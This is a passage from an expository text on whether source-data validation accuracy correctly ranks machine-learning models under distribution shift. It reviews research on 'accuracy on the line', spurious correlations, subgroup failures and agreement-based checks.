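Neither rule can work in every case. Liu and colleagues prove that if two models disagree on some input and the target may be anything, no rule based on source data alone always picks the better model. One possible target contains only that input, labelled with the class the first model predicts, and another labels it with the class the second predicts. Covariate shift rules out at least one of these targets because it requires the relation between input and output to be the same in source and target. The problem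 remains under covariate shift whenever each model is right on some input where the other is wrong, since either input may be more common in the target. Target inputs can show which is more common, while held-out domains rely on an assumption instead.

### Does accuracy on the source rank models correctly?

The strongest evidence for plain source validation comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on held-out source data and on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy for 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of an image benchmark, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the model's settings,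 the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the same line, as an analyst who tunes on source data would hope.

The line usually lies below the diagonal of equal accuracy, so models lose accuracy on the shifted data but keep the same ranking. In the covariance formula, the shift bias is large but varies systematically with source accuracy.

A line that fits many models well can still misrank the few that an analyst is choosing between. If shifted accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 95% on the transformed scale and the line explains 99% of the variation, models typically deviate from it by about one percentage point of accuracy near 85%. The models compared during tuning often differ by less than that.

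Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on the source data had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on slides from a hospital outside the training data. For wildlife photographs, the line explained 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on other images and 54% among networks trained from scratch.

Models can even rank in the opposite order on source and target data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) trained networks that differed only in their random seeds on Camelyon17, and found that higher accuracy at the new hospital sometimes came with lower accuracy on the source data. It attributes this to patterns that help in one distribution but mislead in the other.

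Suppose an object appears against its usual background in 90% of source images but only 10% of target images. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 90% of source images and 10% of target images, while one that uses the object is right on 85% of both. Validation on source images would select the background classifier. Because the object determines the class in both distributions, this is covariate shift, and exact importance weights of 1/9 for usual backgrounds and 9 for unusual ones would give the correct target accuracies, 10% and 85%. However, those weights are hard to estimate from pixels.

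Label errors can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on coloured digits, with colour as a misleading clue. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them exactly, those with higher source accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks fitted the errors. The number of training steps can therefore determine whether source accuracy is a usable score.

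Models with higher source accuracy can tend to do better on the target data as a whole but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per collection and searched the target data for groups of examples on which higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.89 over all the images and −0.77 over a subset of up to 1,000, about 16% of them. The subset included animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 in a subset with about three quarters of the images.

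A search for the most negative correlation will find negative ones, so these figures need some discounting. The researchers did check the subsets on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. In one collection of drawings and photographs, they found only a small subset with a clearly negative correlation, about 6% of the target. The result does not make source validation wrong for the full target, where the positive relation still holds, but it matters for a user whose data resemble the subset, such as someone who places cameras where most pictures are taken at night.

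How often accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data fall along a straight line depends on the benchmark. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift tests whether a model relies on misleading patterns, and shows that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most popular benchmarks do show a strong positive correlation, so they mainly contain shifts that leave the misleading patterns useful. The frequency of straight lines in benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about a new problem in which such a pattern might reverse.

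*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data where the link between a record's origin and its label changes. In only five runs, it found that accuracy on the worst-served group in the source data did not predict worst-group accuracy on the shifted data, but the strength of the shift did. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by their average accuracy over groups, which requires knowing which records contain the misleading pattern. On one data set with correct group labels, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test data, although models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test data. When an automatic method assigned the group labels, selection was about as good as a random choice.

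Source accuracy is most reliable for ranking candidates when they differ widely in overall quality and the same patterns remain useful in the target. It is least reliable when the candidates have similar source accuracy and differ mainly in which patterns they rely on, as networks trained from different random seeds can. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when source and shifted accuracy lie on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other in the two samples lie on almost the same line. When the relation between accuracies is weak, the relation between agreement rates is weak too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can check the relation between agreement rates before collecting any. A weak relation is a reason to distrust a ranking based on source accuracy.
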